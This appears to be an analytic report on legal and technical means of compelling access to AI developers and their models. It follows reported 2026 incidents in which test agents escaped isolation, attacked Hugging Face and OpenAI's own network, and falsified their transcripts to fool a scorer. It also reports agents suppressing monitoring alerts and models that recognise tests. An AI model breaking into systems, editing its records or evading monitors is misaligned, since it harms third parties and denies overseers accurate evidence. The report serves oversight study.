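# Compelling access to AI systems that resist examination: legal powers and technical means

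## Who resists examination, and what an examiner needs to see

Compelled access is access to records, premises, staff or systems that the law lets a public authority obtain without the subject's consent. Bank supervisors, nuclear regulators and drug inspectors rely on it because some of the firms they oversee would not willingly let them in. AI developers, the companies that train and hold AI models, have mostly admitted outside examiners by invitation. That began to change in the second half of 2026, after models under test at two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computers. American state attorneys general sent OpenAI subpoenas, and the European Commission sent both companies requests for information. The Commission was still assessing their answers in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as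 probes loom*.

A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the code that runs them. Someone with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. A model works as an agent when it takes many actions on computers with little or no human direction.

### Resistance by developers and by models

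A developer can resist an examiner as any company can, by refusing, stalling, blacking out passages, answering a narrower question than the one asked, or destroying evidence. Lawyers class such conduct as obstruction when the examination is lawful. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*); OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

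Even a well-meaning developer has some reason to resist examination. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute companies' reluctance to concerns about trade secrets and the privacy of people whose data the systems hold. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add the fear that outsiders will find something embarrassing or legally damaging. They also point out that if examination stays voluntary, developers who agree to it take on risks that those who decline avoid.

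Models can also resist examination. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason. An agent may alter the record of its own actions, or run on machines that no accountable person controls. Fines and court orders have no direct effect on a model, because they work on people and companies with something to lose by disobeying. Even a developer that hands over everything it has may be handing over records that its own agents have falsified.

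### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

One case involves both problems. In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but neither restriction held. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, gives the best count of what followed. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

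The attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, drove most of the activity. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

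Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system before OpenAI, the developer, did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion on 16 July. By then the company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to this activity. They connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th, and OpenAI announced its involvement on the 21st.

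There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI, agents in training had left messages for one another as early as 12 May, and late that month an internal team saw some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July heavy agent activity disabled a shared internal server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the server and resumed testing, but the leaders of its response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating.

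OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to look through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic regards its case as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their adherence to what people intend. Its staff and an outside testing partner had left internet access open by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that there was none, so the models mostly took real systems for part of the exercise. This explanation fits the most serious incident less well than the other two, because in that incident an older model came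 to recognise that the target was real and carried on.

### What there is to examine

After an incident like these, an examiner could ask for documents, people, logs, machines, a working model, its weights or the data behind it, but no single item would have been enough in July.

Documents include safety policies, test results, incident reports and internal messages. An examiner can learn from them what a company knew and promised, and when, which is often what a court needs. They are weaker evidence of how a system behaves. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had escaped from a test environment it described as "highly isolated". Internal documents presumably described the environment in similar terms, and an inspector who read them in June would have been reassured.

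Staff can explain how the pieces fit together and name records that an outsider would not think to request. Charnock and colleagues note that people who work on site may also hear concerns that employees have never raised with management. But staff can only report what they know. If an examiner had interviewed the leaders who handled the server outage on 5 July, they could have given an honest account that omitted the message board, because what the other team saw in May had not reached them. An examiner needs to be free to choose whom to interview, and a company can remove that freedom by nominating its own spokespeople, even if it conceals nothing in particular.

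Logs are the nearest thing to a direct record. For an AI agent, the most useful log is the transcript, which records each action and usually the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline of the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events, and METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages on the board. But agents can falsify transcripts. The agents METR investigated did extensive research into editing or deleting their own, and roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but an inspector reading the transcript would have been fooled too.

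Logs can also be lost by accident. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged server in early July, the repair wiped the first message board. Someone also has to read the logs that survive. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, but nobody examined its records for this purpose until 23 July, when a deliberate search found all three cases within about a day. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable".

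Hosting infrastructure means the servers, network controls and monitoring systems on which models run. Access to it lets an examiner test whether a barrier works, rather than only read that it exists. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the tests exposed a flaw that made certain agent activity much less likely to be monitored, and that METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowledge of the company's own systems. Such findings go out of date quickly because developers constantly change these systems.

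The developer may also not own the infrastructure involved. Anthropic's incidents began in or around test environments belonging to its partner Irregular, so an inspector with access only to Anthropic's offices could have missed much of the evidence. Hugging Face, by contrast, fully controlled the machines under attack but could not tell from them whose model was attacking.

An examiner with a working copy of a model can ask it new questions, recreate an incident and vary the conditions. Transcripts record only what an agent did once, under one set of conditions. A METR post of 28 July lists what outside investigators should try to find out after an incident of this kind, including, as The Decoder reported, whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. Records alone seem unlikely to answer that. Goyal and colleagues point out that METR's investigators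 could not query the main model in the July incident. By late July, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it off from research. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also put the most important source of evidence beyond the examiners' reach. Even with a working copy, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests.

An examiner who has the weights, along with suitable hardware and code, can measure the model's internal activity while it answers and can retrain it to see what changes. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with black-box access did not. Their own experiments had more mixed results. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far inside a model each auditor could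 see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. For detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first step past the output into the model's internal layers. Deeper access added little, and it did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. For measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access. These were simulated audits with simple tools, and Goyal and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an order to hand over weights is always the strongest order a regulator could make.

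An examiner also cannot tell from a model's weights what it did on a particular day. The final version may show no visible trace of behaviour that was obvious halfway through training, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see the intermediate versions that developers save.

A model's training data, and the tasks and rewards used in training, help explain why it behaves as it does. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that complex cheating had become more frequent during the run, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July. That caution seems right, because a pattern in the data and a pattern in behaviour can coincide for other reasons, and confirming the link would mean retraining models under altered conditions. According to The Decoder, METR expects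 a full investigation that includes such causes to take weeks or months, so an examiner could not complete one in a two-day visit.

### Consent, subpoena, inspection and search

How much of this an examiner gets depends on the legal basis for the examination. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what to offer, and the examiner can only walk away or complain in public if that is not enough. When METR's investigators entered OpenAI under such an arrangement, the company set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. A letter from a politician may carry no more force. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI about the July incidents and received a reply that pointed largely to already published material. He wrote again to object that the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

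A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. The recipient does the searching and decides, at least at first, what the order covers. It may withhold material such as confidential legal advice, and it may object that the demand is too broad. If it refuses outright, an American agency generally has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the serious penalties are for defying the court. A subpoena usually comes with a duty to preserve evidence, as in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) to OpenAI. For records that a routine repair can erase, that duty may matter as much as the documents.

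In an administrative inspection, officials go in person to check compliance with regulations. They don't need to suspect anyone of a crime, but they do need a law that covers the industry and sets out what they may see. If the owner turns them away, American inspectors commonly need a warrant. Judges grant these warrants on easier terms than in criminal cases, and in some closely regulated industries inspectors can enter without one.

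A criminal search does not need the owner's consent. Police or federal agents must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a particular crime in a particular place. The warrant then lets them enter, by force if necessary, and take the evidence away. It does not allow a general check on whether a company runs its tests safely, and it does not oblige employees to explain what the agents have seized. That second limit could matter a good deal with AI systems, because encrypted weights are of little use without the keys and people who know how to run the model.

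So far, nearly all public knowledge of the July incident has come from OpenAI, Hugging Face and investigators OpenAI gave access to. Common Dreams quotes two experts who say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. OpenAI has granted access more than once. The harder question is which tools still work when a developer stops answering or the model being examined hides what it does.

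## Subpoenas and other demands for records

The first compulsory tool that American authorities used on OpenAI after July 2026 was the administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's prior approval and with far less suspicion than the police need for a search warrant. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency needs a court to enforce the subpoena, and both sides know this when they negotiate what the company will hand over.

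### From issue to contempt

An agency needs a statute that lets it issue subpoenas, and the same statute limits what it may investigate. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. In early August he had joined a 15-state letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 2026). A company that deletes relevant files after receiving such a letter will have trouble arguing that the deletion was innocent, even though the letter is not a court order.

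The subpoena followed on 20 August. Alabama sent it by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco, with a return date (the deadline for answering) of 10 a.m. on 14 September. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office publicised the demand in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Return dates are often flexible. Lawyers for the two sides commonly agree on search terms, put the most important files first and deliver the rest in batches over weeks or months.

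Meanwhile, the company must preserve the records it has. Alabama ordered OpenAI to immediately report any loss of relevant documents. For documents that no longer exist, OpenAI must name whoever destroyed them and give the date, manner and reason. This would require OpenAI to explain the loss of the agents' first message board.

The recipient can object that a demand is vague, irrelevant or too expensive to meet, or that some of the material is privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. A company that withholds privileged documents normally lists them in a privilege log. Alabama wants each entry to give the document's type, date, author, recipients and general subject, and the reason for withholding it, so that the state can challenge a doubtful claim without reading the document. The subpoena also allows OpenAI to black out passages only if they are privileged, not merely because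 they contain trade secrets.

Whoever compiles the answer must sign an affidavit. It includes the standard statements that the search was diligent and that the answers are complete to the best of the signatory's knowledge. But the signatory must also swear, without that qualification, that nobody has falsified or altered any document in the company's possession. Lawyers wrote the form with dishonest employees in mind, but an OpenAI employee could hardly swear to that statement after METR found that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts. OpenAI would presumably have to attach an explanation.

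If talks fail, the agency petitions a court. In California, for example, a state department asks the superior court to order the recipient to appear and explain the refusal. If the judge finds the demand proper, he or she orders the company to comply. The company is in contempt of court only if it disobeys that order. The judge can then impose fines that grow by the day or jail a responsible individual until the company produces the documents. Alabama would also have to show that its chosen court has jurisdiction over a company based in California. The fact that OpenAI has customers in Alabama would help show this, but arguing the point would take time.

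### The test for enforcement

Agencies usually win when they ask a court to enforce a demand for records. In the leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers refused to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports showing that they had obeyed its earlier order to stop coordinating their prices. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, requiring only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not be too indefinite, and the information be reasonably relevant. According to the Court's syllabus, agencies have "a legitimate right to satisfy themselves" that companies are behaving lawfully, so they need not suspect a violation. The Court also rejected the producers' complaint about the burden, partly because they had never asked the FTC for easier terms. A company that plans to challenge a demand in court as excessive therefore has good reason to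 negotiate first.

In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued a summons to re-examine a company's tax returns after the normal time limit, which it could do only if there had been fraud. The company's president demanded to see the grounds for suspicion. The Supreme Court held that the IRS did not need probable cause. It had to show that the investigation had a legitimate purpose, that the material might be relevant to that purpose, that the IRS did not already have it, and that officials had followed the required procedures. A judge can still refuse to enforce a summons if the agency is using it to harass someone or to gain leverage in another dispute. Courts have since applied much the same test to other federal agencies.

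OpenAI's best argument against Alabama would probably be that the records are irrelevant. The state is investigating deception of consumers, and no consumer in Alabama could use the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. Alabama could reply that consumers bought OpenAI's other products partly because of its public assurances about safety, and that records of the model would show whether those assurances were true. That link would probably satisfy the loose test in *Morton Salt*. A regulator with a mandate over AI safety would not have to link the records to consumer deception.

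An agency can wait a long time for documents even if it wins in court. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC*, a warehouse worker lost her job after maternity leave in 2007, and the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints was still litigating over its subpoena to her employer when the Supreme Court ruled in 2017. Recipients have also gained another court in which to challenge demands. In April 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, the Supreme Court unanimously let a religious nonprofit challenge a New Jersey demand for donor information in federal court, according to the law firm Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*. New Jersey had issued the demand in November 2023. In June 2026 the nonprofit was asking a federal judge to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS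 Ruling* (2026). An AI developer might well lose a similar claim, because donor lists raise questions of free association that its test logs do not. But even a losing claim can take months to resolve, and AI developers replace their models faster than courts decide these cases.

### What Alabama can reach

Alabama made 16 requests. Several concern the July intrusion: the staff involved, every network and account the agents touched, how OpenAI found out, the harm done, and all related documents. Others cover safety measures and the policies for testing models. Alabama also wants records of any other occasion when OpenAI's models broke into a system or used exposed credentials, and of the notes that agents reportedly left for future versions of themselves. One request covers evaluations that push models towards "advanced exploitation", including ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In four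 places the state asks for written answers, such as a detailed description of the safety measures in force, as well as existing files.

Alabama's lawyers defined the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's published accounts as they stood on particular days in August, so that later edits to a blog post could not narrow the demand. They also asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, with no limit on dates. That request could lead Alabama to the people most worth interviewing, and to information that employees would risk their jobs by volunteering. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact for METR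 and Redwood Research. A company spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Request 7 has the least certain scope. It asks for "all materials" relating to the pre-release model that OpenAI had described, which, taken literally, includes the model's weights. Alabama does not define "materials", but the word can hardly be narrower than "documents", which it does define. That definition borrows from Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, under which a recording consists of "letters, words, numbers, or their equivalent recorded in any manner". Weights are numbers on a storage device, so they fit. The definition also treats each differing version as a separate document, and the instructions call for all earlier versions, so a literal reading would also cover every intermediate copy of the model that OpenAI saved during training.

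Judging by the rest of the subpoena, its drafters had paper and email in mind. It requires OpenAI to convert most documents into page images at 300 dots per inch and deliver them on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive to an office in Montgomery. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive, so security is a bigger problem than storage. OpenAI would object that it should not send a model capable of breaking into other companies' networks to a consumer-protection office, and a judge would probably agree, or at least insist on a safer arrangement. *Morton Salt* also offers some support for a narrow reading. The Court warned that its ruling did not let the commission demand, under the name of "reports", things that the word does not reasonably cover. A lawyer for OpenAI could similarly argue that the word "document" does not reasonably cover a working model.

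The text gives even less support for a right to run the model. Alabama asks OpenAI to produce, identify and describe things, but it doesn't ask to question a model, watch it work or repeat the July test. The instructions require OpenAI to supply the keys needed to review proprietary databases and to preserve the databases' functions, and a state lawyer might try to stretch that requirement to cover an encrypted model. Even if the attempt succeeded, Alabama would have the files without the specialised hardware, secure premises or staff to use them. The transcripts, test results and internal messages would be more useful to the state, and they all clearly fall within the definition.

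It is unclear how much of this Alabama has received. On 16 September, two days after the deadline, its chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said the state had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026) adds that the state wanted to know what had happened and how OpenAI would fix it before deciding on further legal action. Production is often still incomplete shortly after a deadline, so this alone is weak evidence of resistance.

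### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's experience is better evidence, though it comes mostly from the state's side. At the end of September the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The state says it received only public material, such as "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which summarised selected incidents. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

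OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to a technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Smalley quotes a version of the statement that also mentions notices to affected organisations. Neither version addresses the allegation about what OpenAI gave the state and what it withheld. A company can publish a long report and still answer a subpoena narrowly, and one facing lawsuits has an obvious reason to do both.

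Duball reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. If the few dozen messages California received were only some of those notices, with redactions, the state learned little about what happened inside the company. But the state's letters and OpenAI's objections are not public, and no court has yet decided whose account is right. There may have been legitimate disputes about scope, privilege or the security of the files. OpenAI was also answering a broad subpoena, described in eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, that 42 states had served in June about advertising, health data and the treatment of children.

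California sued over the underlying conduct, under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, about seven weeks after announcing the subpoena. A petition to enforce the subpoena would have been a smaller case, but it could have won the state only the documents. A lawsuit lets the state seek changes to OpenAI's practices, and it opens discovery, the stage of litigation in which each party can demand evidence from the other under a judge's supervision. But the state had to make its allegations with the evidence it already had. If a case is weaker or an attorney general has fewer staff, an evasive answer to a subpoena could end the matter.

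### Firms that must keep records and answer questions

Securities regulators rely much less on this kind of bargaining. Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires brokers and dealers to make and keep the records that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes. SEC staff may examine those records at any reasonable time without a subpoena, and firms must provide copies promptly on request. SEC rules also set how long firms must keep each type of record, such as three years for business messages and six for certain ledgers.

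An ordinary company can often truthfully answer a subpoena by saying that it never kept the file, but a broker commits a violation by failing to keep a required record. Starting in late 2021, the SEC penalised dozens of financial firms because employees had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. The SEC did not have to show that any of the messages concealed wrongdoing.

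To prevent tampering, the rules also require a broker that stores records electronically either to use a format that nobody can rewrite or to keep an audit trail that shows each change or deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original. A similar rule for AI developers would be useful where agents edit their own transcripts. It would have to require developers to keep the audit trail where the agents could not reach it, since the rules for brokers were written for changes made by employees with names and logins. An examiner of trading firms might also want source code, which an audit trail would not provide, and proposals to give regulators access to that code have met separate resistance.

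The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, has no subpoena power. Its Rule 8210 requires member firms and the people who work for them to produce records and testify under oath when its staff ask. If they don't comply, FINRA can suspend them on 21 days' notice. A person or firm that has not sought to lift the suspension within three months of the notice is automatically barred or expelled. FINRA does not usually need a judge to enforce the rule, because a broker who cannot belong to FINRA generally cannot deal with the public. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), however, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

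AI developers have no equivalent membership to lose. OpenAI and other companies agreed with the White House in autumn 2026 on a framework that includes independent auditing, but Duball describes it as nonbinding, and a company could ignore an auditor's questions and keep training models. Copying Rule 8210 would therefore first require something like a licence. A regulator could instead make the duty a condition of government contracts or access to computing power, though a developer with enough money and hardware of its own might accept losing either.

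The United States briefly tried a continuing duty to report. A 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to provide information on training, the protection of weights and the results of safety tests. The developers chose and ran these tests themselves. The legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces the requirement to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The memo describes the indefinite duty as unusual, because past governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries, but it considers the public arguments against the duty's legality weak. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act's authorisation then ran only to September 2025, so any later use would depend on renewal by Congress.

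### Self-incrimination and privilege

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in 1906 that corporations do not have this protection, reasoning that a state that grants a company its existence and privileges may check how the company uses them. An AI company whose agents broke into another company's systems therefore can't invoke the Fifth Amendment, even though hacking is a crime.

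*Braswell v. United States* (1988) closed an obvious loophole in the rule. Randy Braswell was the president and only shareholder of two companies, and a federal grand jury demanded their records from him. He argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally by confirming that the records existed and that he had them. The Court ruled five to four that he held the records on the companies' behalf and had to produce them, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell himself had delivered them. The four dissenting justices thought this limit was a poor substitute for the protection he had lost, since prosecutors could still use the contents to convict him.

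Individual employees can still refuse to answer questions whose answers might incriminate them. An OpenAI engineer who switched off a safeguard could decline to testify about it, but the company would have to produce the engineer's messages about doing so. The company must also answer written questions through someone who can do so without self-incrimination. A large company can usually find such a person, but this is harder when only one or two people understand a system. A record of what those people typed does not always explain why they typed it. Brokers have less protection when they refuse to answer. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body, so a broker who invokes the Fifth Amendment against a Rule 8210 request can still lose the right to work in the industry.

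Legal privilege is more useful to companies, and more open to abuse. It covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts. OpenAI could withhold a lawyer's memo about the July incident but not the logs the memo drew on. The hard cases are internal investigations that lawyers supervise but that the company would have needed anyway. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers' lawyers an outside firm's forensic report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the judge concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same one without a lawsuit. AI companies investigate their models' misbehaviour for ordinary engineering reasons, so a court could well treat their reports the same way.

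### Evidence through private lawsuits

Private litigants have obtained some material from OpenAI that no American regulator is publicly known to have seen. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and later fought alongside other news publishers for access to training data and users' ChatGPT conversations.

The parties used supervised inspection for the training data. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data without taking it away. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered many of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the publishers had to redo much of the work. The publishers' lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the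 deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested. Either way, the incident exposed a weakness in such inspections, because the company being examined controls the machines on which the examiners store their work.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost, but its duty to save new conversations ended that September. The publishers then sought a sample to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI had offered 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but later proposed to search them itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in November 2025, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026, a little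 over two years into the case.

That is much more than California says it received, and it shows how much data a court will order a company to produce when a specific claim makes it relevant. But litigation is an awkward way to investigate safety. The publishers were looking for copied articles, and a protective order restricts what they can do with anything else they find. A plaintiff also needs an injury that supports a lawsuit, must be able to pay for years of litigation, and has to resist settling. Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff after July, chose to work with OpenAI.

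Discovery, unlike Alabama's subpoena, can include testing. The federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, data and objects that the other side controls, and California's rules for its own courts are similar. In the Times case, the parties argued about how many queries the publishers' experts could put to OpenAI's models and who would pay for them. Now that California has sued, it could ask a judge to let its experts run tests too. OpenAI would have strong security objections to reviving the model from July, and the judge would have little precedent to follow.

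### Limits of existing records

Without a lawsuit, an agency can only collect records and ask questions about the past. Alabama can learn what OpenAI believed about its test environment, and perhaps that some employees doubted it, but the state cannot test the environment by trying to break out of it. If OpenAI never tested whether an agent would attack a hospital as readily as a software company, no document has the result, and the state cannot use its subpoena to order the experiment.

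The records depend on what the company noticed. California's figure of more than 80 incidents can include only those OpenAI found. According to another passage in the complaint, noted by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The problem can also arise without concealment. If a state had subpoenaed Anthropic in June for all its documents about intrusions by its models, before the company went looking for such intrusions, Anthropic would probably have replied, in good faith and under oath, that it had none.

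## Entering premises: the powers of drug inspectors

Inspectors who can enter a company's premises do not have to rely on what the company has noticed or written down. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had this power over drug factories, but it was weak at first. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required inspectors to get the owner's permission before entering, yet made it a crime to refuse them. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court held that this combination was too confusing to support the conviction of an apple processor's president who had refused entry. Congress removed the need for permission the next year.

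### How an inspection works

Section 704 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets FDA employees enter any factory, warehouse or other establishment that makes, processes, packs or holds drugs. They must show their credentials and give whoever is in charge a written notice, but they do not have to suspect a violation. The inspection must be reasonable in its timing, limits and manner. Open Casebook points out that an inspection that breaks these conditions falls outside the statute and becomes an unconstitutional search.

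The inspectors can bring the written notice with them. According to FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), the agency usually gives drug plants no warning of routine visits or of visits prompted by a particular concern. It usually calls ahead before inspecting a plant for a new drug application and before visits abroad. In 2025 the agency said it would make more surprise visits to foreign plants.

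At a plant that makes medicines for people, inspectors can examine "all things therein" that bear on whether the company is breaking the Act, including its records, processes and controls. They can copy records and take samples, for which they leave a receipt. The FDA also expects to take photographs, although the general inspection power does not explicitly cover them. Inspectors cannot examine financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, or certain research data.

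Inspectors also talk to staff, and sometimes learn that the records are false. *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a case at Laboratorios Jaloma, a Mexican drug maker. A microbiologist there had recorded routine samples as collected, then admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them. A regulator that had only requested the records might have found nothing wrong.

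Before leaving, inspectors must give the company a written report of any conditions suggesting that its drugs are filthy or made in unsanitary surroundings. In practice they use Form 483, which lists a wider range of apparent violations. Companies normally answer within 15 business days. If the answer does not satisfy the FDA, the agency may publish a warning letter, hold up approval of the company's new drugs and inspect again. It cannot bring its own lawsuits and depends on the Department of Justice for civil and criminal remedies (Congressional Research Service, 2014).

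### The refusal rule

Refusing entry is a crime, but until 2012 it did not change the legal status of the company's drugs. Under section 501(j), which Congress added to the Act that year, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant that made or held it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". A company cannot lawfully ship an adulterated drug across state lines. "Adulterated" usually describes a drug that is contaminated or too weak, but under section 501(j) the FDA does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug.

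This removes much of the benefit of hiding something. If a drug maker keeps inspectors away from a dirty machine, its drugs are legally adulterated, which is the same result it might have faced if the inspectors had seen the machine. By contrast, a company that answers a subpoena evasively can keep selling its products while the lawyers argue.

The guidance gives examples of each kind of conduct, though the FDA says the categories overlap. A plant can delay an inspection by leaving the investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without documents or anyone to talk to. It can deny an inspection by sending its staff home and telling the investigator that it is not producing anything. It can limit an inspection by stopping production so that nobody can watch it, or by removing columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over. A company can also refuse passively, by leaving a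 door locked or ignoring an investigator's calls when employees are clearly at work.

The FDA accepts reasonable explanations. A plant can keep an investigator out of a sterile area until they have put on the right clothing, and it can take longer to produce records stored elsewhere. The guidance does not bind companies or the agency, so a drug maker could still argue in court that some of the guidance's examples go beyond the statute.

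Most of this would carry over to AI with little change. A developer could limit what an inspector sees by pausing its internal agents during a visit, or by exporting their transcripts without the chain of thought. It could also have good reasons for delay. Requiring an inspector to pass a security check before getting access to a model's weights seems as reasonable as requiring one to wear a gown in a drug plant.

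FDA's *Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2024) describes how the Chinese drug maker limited an inspection in March 2024. The company blacked out ingredient weights and all the critical settings in its manufacturing records. When inspectors asked for a list of corrective measures going back to 2016, it gave them only the list for 2024. Managers kept the inspectors out of one manufacturing room and forbade photographs of two filling machines that were labeled "clean" but were dirty and falling apart. The inspectors warned that they would record these restrictions as refusals. The managers acknowledged the warning but did not change their minds.

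The company said its top management required it to protect the information in the records. An AI developer would probably say something similar about trade secrets. The FDA did not accept the excuse. Federal law already forbids FDA employees to reveal trade secrets they learn through inspections. In August 2024 the FDA put the company's products on an import alert, which lets officials detain shipments at the border without examining them. In a warning letter that October, it declared the drugs adulterated, both because the company had limited the inspection and because its manufacturing was poor, and demanded the full records.

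Vikshara Trading & Investments, an Indian company, went further. According to *FDA Import Alert for inadequate Inspection Management*, the company told the FDA a week before a planned visit that striking workers had blocked the entrance. The agency cancelled the visit, then obtained evidence that the plant was still manufacturing. When an investigator got in some months later, the company had locked doors and turned off lights, and the investigator had to inspect parts of the plant by flashlight. The FDA put Vikshara on two import alerts.

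### Demands for records and import bans

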